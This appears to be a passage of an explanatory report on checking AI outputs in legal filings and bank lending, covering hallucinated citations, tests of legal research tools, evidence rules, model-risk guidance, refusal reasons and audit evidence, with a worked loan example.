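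Researchers could estimate the rate of invented citations directly by drawing a random sample of briefs from public court records, running every citation through a lookup tool and having a person check those the tool can't find. This sampling audit, like those described earlier, would take much less human work than one for discharge letters because software could do most of the labelling. It wouldn't show which false citations came from AI.

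### Real cases cited for the wrong point

In *Flycatcher*, looking up the citations would have exposed the 14 invented cases but not the false quotations attributed to eight real ones. Finding those quotations requires searching each opinion for the quoted words. A false paraphrase is harder to find because there are no exact words to search for. Someone has to read the opinion and perhaps decide whether a sentence was part of the court's reasoning or only a passing remark.

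Reading a case takes far longer than looking it up. If the relevant parts of an opinion take 15 minutes to read, reading 60 cases takes 15 hours, while looking them up takes two. Yuvaraj's verification-value paradox applies most strongly here, although a lawyer who found the cases herself would also have had to read them. AI checkers can't yet replace the reading, because the models in Verma's tests missed many citations to the wrong page.

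Even a case that supports the point may no longer be good law. Commercial citators can show this, but they require a paid subscription. Free Law Project is building a free citator.

Mistakes are hardest to find when every statement about the cases is true. Hicks describes recent research by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, on briefs written by AI models. Even the strongest models' briefs sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, left out good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A lawyer who checks every citation can still miss a dropped argument, because she has to know the case well to notice that it's missing.

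### Tests of legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools reduce the risk of invented cases by having a model answer from documents retrieved from a legal database. In *Hallucination-Free?* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested how well this worked. They wrote 202 questions in advance and put them to three commercial tools and GPT-4. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on a particular court or date, and some contained a false premise, such as asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had joined the majority.

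The researchers read each answer and counted it as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or claimed support from a source that didn't provide it. By this definition, the commercial tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the same range. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

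The test showed that using a legal database reduces a tool's errors but doesn't eliminate them. When a tool retrieves real documents, its errors more often involve real cases whose content it misstates, and checking that a case exists can't catch those errors. But the researchers chose some questions because they were difficult, so the percentages don't show how often the tools failed in everyday work. The vendors have also changed their products since the test.

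Later results are better but hard to compare with earlier ones. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that three legal research tools and ChatGPT each scored between 74% and 78% on about 200 questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, took part, so the test doesn't show how much the tools in the Stanford study have improved.

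Specialised tools still appear in court decisions about false citations. Vaquill reports that in an April 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk of false citations remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. Most of the American entries involving lawyers don't include the name of the tool responsible, so the database can't show which tools are safest.

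### The duty to read

Rule 11 of the American Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covered these cases. Under it, a lawyer who files a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), where a brief cited a case invented by ChatGPT, the Second Circuit held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist and are valid.

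The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, also from 2024, lets lawyers check less when they have tested a tool. But for court filings, it tells them to review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors before submitting them. A good test record may help a lawyer decide which tool to use, but she still has to read the cases she cites.

Courts punish some breaches more severely than others. Judge Failla had to find bad faith before she could sanction Feldman on her own initiative, and it was enough that he knew false citations were highly likely and avoided finding out whether there were any. The lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin*, who also hadn't checked her citations, apologised and received only an admonishment.

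### AI output as evidence

A court may also have to decide whether to accept an AI output as evidence. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a trust, an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculation of damages. He couldn't remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. The judge asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a fund would have grown to, and got three different answers, between about $948,000 and $951,000. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

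Even identical answers could all have been wrong, so the expert would have done better to calculate the value from the fund's published returns and show his work.

Many AI outputs can't be recalculated so easily. Suppose an insurer offers as evidence a program's estimate that a car in a dashcam video was travelling at 50 miles an hour. The insurer first has to authenticate the estimate, which under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence means producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the estimate is what the insurer claims. The insurer can describe the program and show that it produces accurate results. This standard is fairly low, because the judge doesn't have to be convinced that the program is accurate.

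If an expert witness had estimated the speed, the insurer would have to meet the stricter Rule 702. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The insurer would have to show that, more likely than not:

- the output helps the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- it is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
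- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. Under its draft explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to those of the case. For the insurer, tests on daytime motorway footage might not be enough if the accident happened at night on a country road. The rule would require evidence that the system works, but the car's true speed could remain unknown.

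The federal judiciary's advisory committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, over the objection of the Justice Department's representative, and took public comments until 16 February 2026. Some critics argued that existing rules were sufficient, and others that the rule might encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert whom the other side could question. Rule 707 isn't in force and can't take effect before December 2027, even if it passes every remaining stage, including the Supreme Court and a review period in Congress.

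## Finance: from the source figure to the credit decision and the accounts

A bank deciding on a business loan can look up the profit in the borrower's published accounts. It then calculates ratios from that profit, estimates the risk of default and includes an expected loss in its own accounts. A checker can follow the arithmetic throughout, but the later figures depend on judgements that she can't look up.

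### One profit figure in five documents

Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow $10 million for five years. Its annual filing shows an operating profit of $12 million, after deducting the $4 million it spent on closing a factory. With the new loan, it would owe $48 million in total. An AI system summarises the filing, an analyst uses the summary in a memo, and the bank approves the loan.

| Document | What it contains | What a checker can recompute | What remains a judgement |
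|---|---|---|---|
| Company filing | Profit of $12 million, after closure costs of $4 million | The total, from the company's ledger | How long the machines will last; which customers will pay |
| AI summary | Profit of $16 million "excluding one-off costs" | 12 + 4 = 16 | Whether the closure was a one-off |
| Analyst's memo | Debt is 3 times profit | 48 / 16 = 3 | Whether that is safe for this business |
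| Credit decision | 6% risk of default over five years; approved | The score, by rerunning the model | Whether to accept a 6% risk |
| Bank's own reports | Expected loss of $240,000 | $10 million × 6% × 40% | The 6%, and the 40% the bank expects to lose in a default |

All the arithmetic is correct. But if the company closes a factory every other year, the closure costs aren't one-offs. Once they are deducted, its debt is 4 times its profit, and the credit model might put the risk of default at 15%. The expected loss would rise to $600,000. Someone starting from the bank's own reports would have to work back to the AI summary to find the assumption responsible.

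Listed American companies publish their accounts with machine-readable tags that identify each figure's company, measure, period and currency. Software can use these tags to confirm the $12 million and the $4 million almost instantly. The $16 million usually has no tag, because American accounting rules don't define profit "excluding one-off costs". The bank could store that figure as a formula that adds the two tagged figures, along with the name of the person who decided to exclude the closure.

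### Tying an answer to its evidence

Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, describes a system that keeps financial evidence in a knowledge graph, a network in which every item and link has a type. It answers a question roughly as follows:

1. It identifies the company, the financial measure and the period in the question.
2. It follows links from these to pieces of evidence, and rejects any that belong to another company.
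3. It ranks the rest. Matching words count for 45% of the score, and the links, the measure and the period make up the remainder.
4. It gives the best pieces to a language model, which writes an answer with citations.
5. It saves a record of the evidence it chose, with a chain from each piece to a page, a filing and a company.

The full design would also connect explanations to figures, but the test didn't cover this part. For example, a finance manager might explain a cost difference by commenting that the company had turned contractors into employees faster than planned. That comment could carry the label "causal driver", a confidence of 0.82 and the name of the person who confirmed it.

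Lunyakin compared the graph with ordinary keyword search on 145 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. The citation score combines the share of an answer's citations that were correct with the share of the correct sources that the answer cited.

| Measure | Keyword search | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked correct | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| Citation score (1 is perfect) | 0.463 | 0.515 |
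| Evidence from the wrong company | 16.8% | 0% |
| Evidence from the wrong period | 23.0% | 20.5% |

The graph improved the citations slightly but not the answers. For a question about Amazon's 2019 net income, keyword search ranked a page from Nike's filing first. The graph ranked the right Amazon page first, followed by two pieces of evidence from 2017. Both versions gave the correct answer.

Every piece of evidence the graph selected had a complete chain back to its filing, but when the question named a period, one in five pieces came from a different period. A reviewer who checked only for complete chains would have approved these too. Lunyakin plans to test a strict rule for the period, like the one for the company.

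The test was also easier than real work, because the system chose from 189 prepared pieces of evidence instead of searching whole filings. A keyword search could also filter by company. The chains cover the evidence the model received, not each statement it wrote, so an answer can still include a sentence the evidence doesn't support. Nobody has yet measured whether such records save reviewers time.

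The low accuracy is weak evidence about leading models, because Lunyakin used a small model and a strict automatic scorer that rejected many paraphrases. Larger models do better on a different test, Vals AI's Finance Agent, whose 537 questions range from looking up a figure to building a financial model. The best model answered 46.8% correctly in April 2025, and Anthropic reported 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Newer models may score higher. At 60.7%, an analyst would still get about four wrong answers in ten and would not know which ones were wrong.

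### How a bank validates its credit model

Three US agencies jointly issue guidance to banks on validating models. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). It describes three parts of validation, along with independent challenge by experts.

The validator first checks whether the model is conceptually sound by examining its design, assumptions and data. In the example, she might find that the developers trained the credit model on profits after closure costs. If an analyst then enters $16 million, the manufacturer will look safer than it is, even though the model works as designed. The agencies warn that a sound model can still be risky if a bank misuses it.

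She then compares forecasts with outcomes. Of 500 borrowers with a forecast default risk of 6%, about 30 should default. If 45 do, the model may understate the risk, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once. The comparison also leaves out applicants the bank refused, so it can't show whether the model wrongly rejects good borrowers. The bank could find out by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse, but few banks would want to try this with $10 million loans.

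Outcomes on a five-year loan arrive late, so the bank also has to monitor the model in the meantime. Early warnings include missed payments in the first year and a change in the kinds of companies that apply.

Independent challenge, which the agencies call "effective challenge", requires experts who understand the model, are independent enough to criticise it and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A validator who finds the problem with the $16 million but can't get anyone to fix it doesn't meet the last requirement.

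### What changed in April 2026

The new guidance replaced a 2011 version that called for a review of each model at least once a year. Banks can now set the frequency themselves and do less work on models that matter little. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes.

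The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and also generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the example, it covers the credit model but not the AI summary or the debt ratio, so the step that turned $12 million into $16 million is outside its scope. A validator can still question that step when examining the credit model, because the agencies treat input quality as part of a model's risk.

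Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means for banks. According to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June opinion article in American Banker, existing risk-management expectations still apply, and the agencies left these systems out partly because they change too fast for a fixed framework. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another American Banker opinion article, emphasises that bankers must work out many of the risks themselves, especially those of AI agents.

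The guidance supports the first reading, because a footnote tells banks to use their own risk management to decide on controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. Examiners have also paid attention to these tools. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. By October, they were asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). But the second reading describes the practical problem well, because a bank still has to decide for itself how accurate an AI summary must be and how many summaries to check.

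In April, the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, to collect views before any new rules. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the American government's new term for artificial intelligence.) Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls the framework the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator, and notes that it mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do.

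The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure, so a simple program that can make payments may need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that validating a system such as the AI summarizer once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a vendor changes the model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover rare but harmful errors as well as average performance.

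National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* suggests that banks keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including inputs, sources, approvals and overrides. It also cites the framework's warning that approving outputs in high volumes can undermine human oversight. An analyst who approves 60 summaries in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which leaves little time to check the filing to see whether a factory closure was really a one-off.

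In a footnote, the OCC (2026) discloses that it prepared the framework itself with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. A reader can't tell from the footnote which parts the AI drafted or what the human checked.

### Why was this applicant refused?

An American lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, the lender can't simply write that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

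Even when a model is completely transparent, there can be more than one accurate account of why it refused an applicant. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 75. Under the commentary, the lender can identify the main reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
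|---|---|---|---|
| Level of debt | 20 | 32 | 26 |
| Payment history | 30 | 33 | 42 |
| Time in job | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 77 | 88 |

She falls furthest short on debt when compared with people who just passed, and on payment history when compared with all applicants, by 12 points in each case. Both are legitimate main reasons, but improving either factor by 12 points would raise her score to only 72, three points short of passing.

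A more complex model may not add up points. It might, for example, count debt heavily only for self-employed applicants. Software can estimate how much each factor contributed, but the estimate again depends on which applicants it uses for comparison. The lender can test a stated reason by changing only that factor, as with the postcode in the earlier example. If the score doesn't move, the stated reason is probably wrong, although a factor can also have no effect until another one changes.

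Using a language model to write the refusal letter also risks giving the applicant a plausible but false reason. If the model is given only the application and the decision, it may well cite her debts because debts are a common reason for refusal, even if the credit model refused her for something else. To avoid this, the lender should have the credit model's software select the reasons and use the language model only to word them.

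When a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons in the refusal letter must come from what the officer actually considered. Suppose he refuses an applicant because an AI memo wrongly lists two missed payments. Because the letter would give that specific reason, she could check it against her bank statements and show that the bank was wrong.

European law gives applicants a similar right when a decision is automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

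### What counts as evidence in an audit

The manufacturer's $240,000 expected loss becomes part of a much larger total in the bank's accounts, and an external auditor has to judge whether that total is reasonable. American auditing standards require her to collect enough relevant and reliable evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and original documents are more reliable than copies.

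An AI summary of a loan agreement can help an auditor find evidence, but it doesn't replace the agreement. If she uses AI to extract the interest rates from 5,000 agreements, she needs a reason to rely on the results, such as having checked a random sample against the originals. She also has to document her work so that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can understand what she did, what she found and how she reached her conclusions.

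A $360,000 mistake on one loan hardly matters to a large bank. But if the bank's AI system leaves out recurring costs in the same way for 1,000 similar loans, the bank will underestimate its expected losses by $360 million. An auditor who recalculates those losses from the AI summaries will not find the error. To find it, she has to check the borrowers' filings, and if she uses her own AI system to read them, it may make the same mistake.

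Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI. It reported in June 2025 that the firms didn't formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. A firm could therefore know that a tool was popular but not whether it helped auditors find more misstatements.

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, published a staff report on generative AI in July 2024. The audit firms its staff spoke to mostly used the technology for administration and research, and said that people remained responsible for the work. The report is more than two years old, and auditors have probably found more uses for the technology since. It was based on conversations, so it can't show how often the firms' staff missed an AI error.

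### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Deloitte, one of the world's largest audit and consulting firms, had to correct a report in 2025 because nobody had caught its false references before publication. Australia's employment department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, a review of the system the department uses to penalise jobseekers automatically. After the department published it in July, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge in the case about Robodebt, the unlawful benefits scheme described earlier.

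Deloitte's corrected version, published in October, disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o for part of the work. It listed 127 references, down from 141. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, but didn't publicly confirm that AI had caused the errors. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

The false references should have been easy to find, since looking up all 141 references at two minutes each would have taken less than five hours. Deloitte's reviewers and the department could each have done this, or at least checked a sample, but the errors were found only because an outside expert knew the subject.

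Rudge also noted that the new version replaced some false references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims hadn't been based on any particular source. The same can happen in a credit memo. If an analyst writes that the manufacturer's closure costs won't recur and cites a management statement that doesn't exist, a colleague may find a real document that says something similar. Before accepting the replacement, the bank should ask why the analyst believed the claim. If there was no good reason, it should recalculate the loan using a profit of $12 million.
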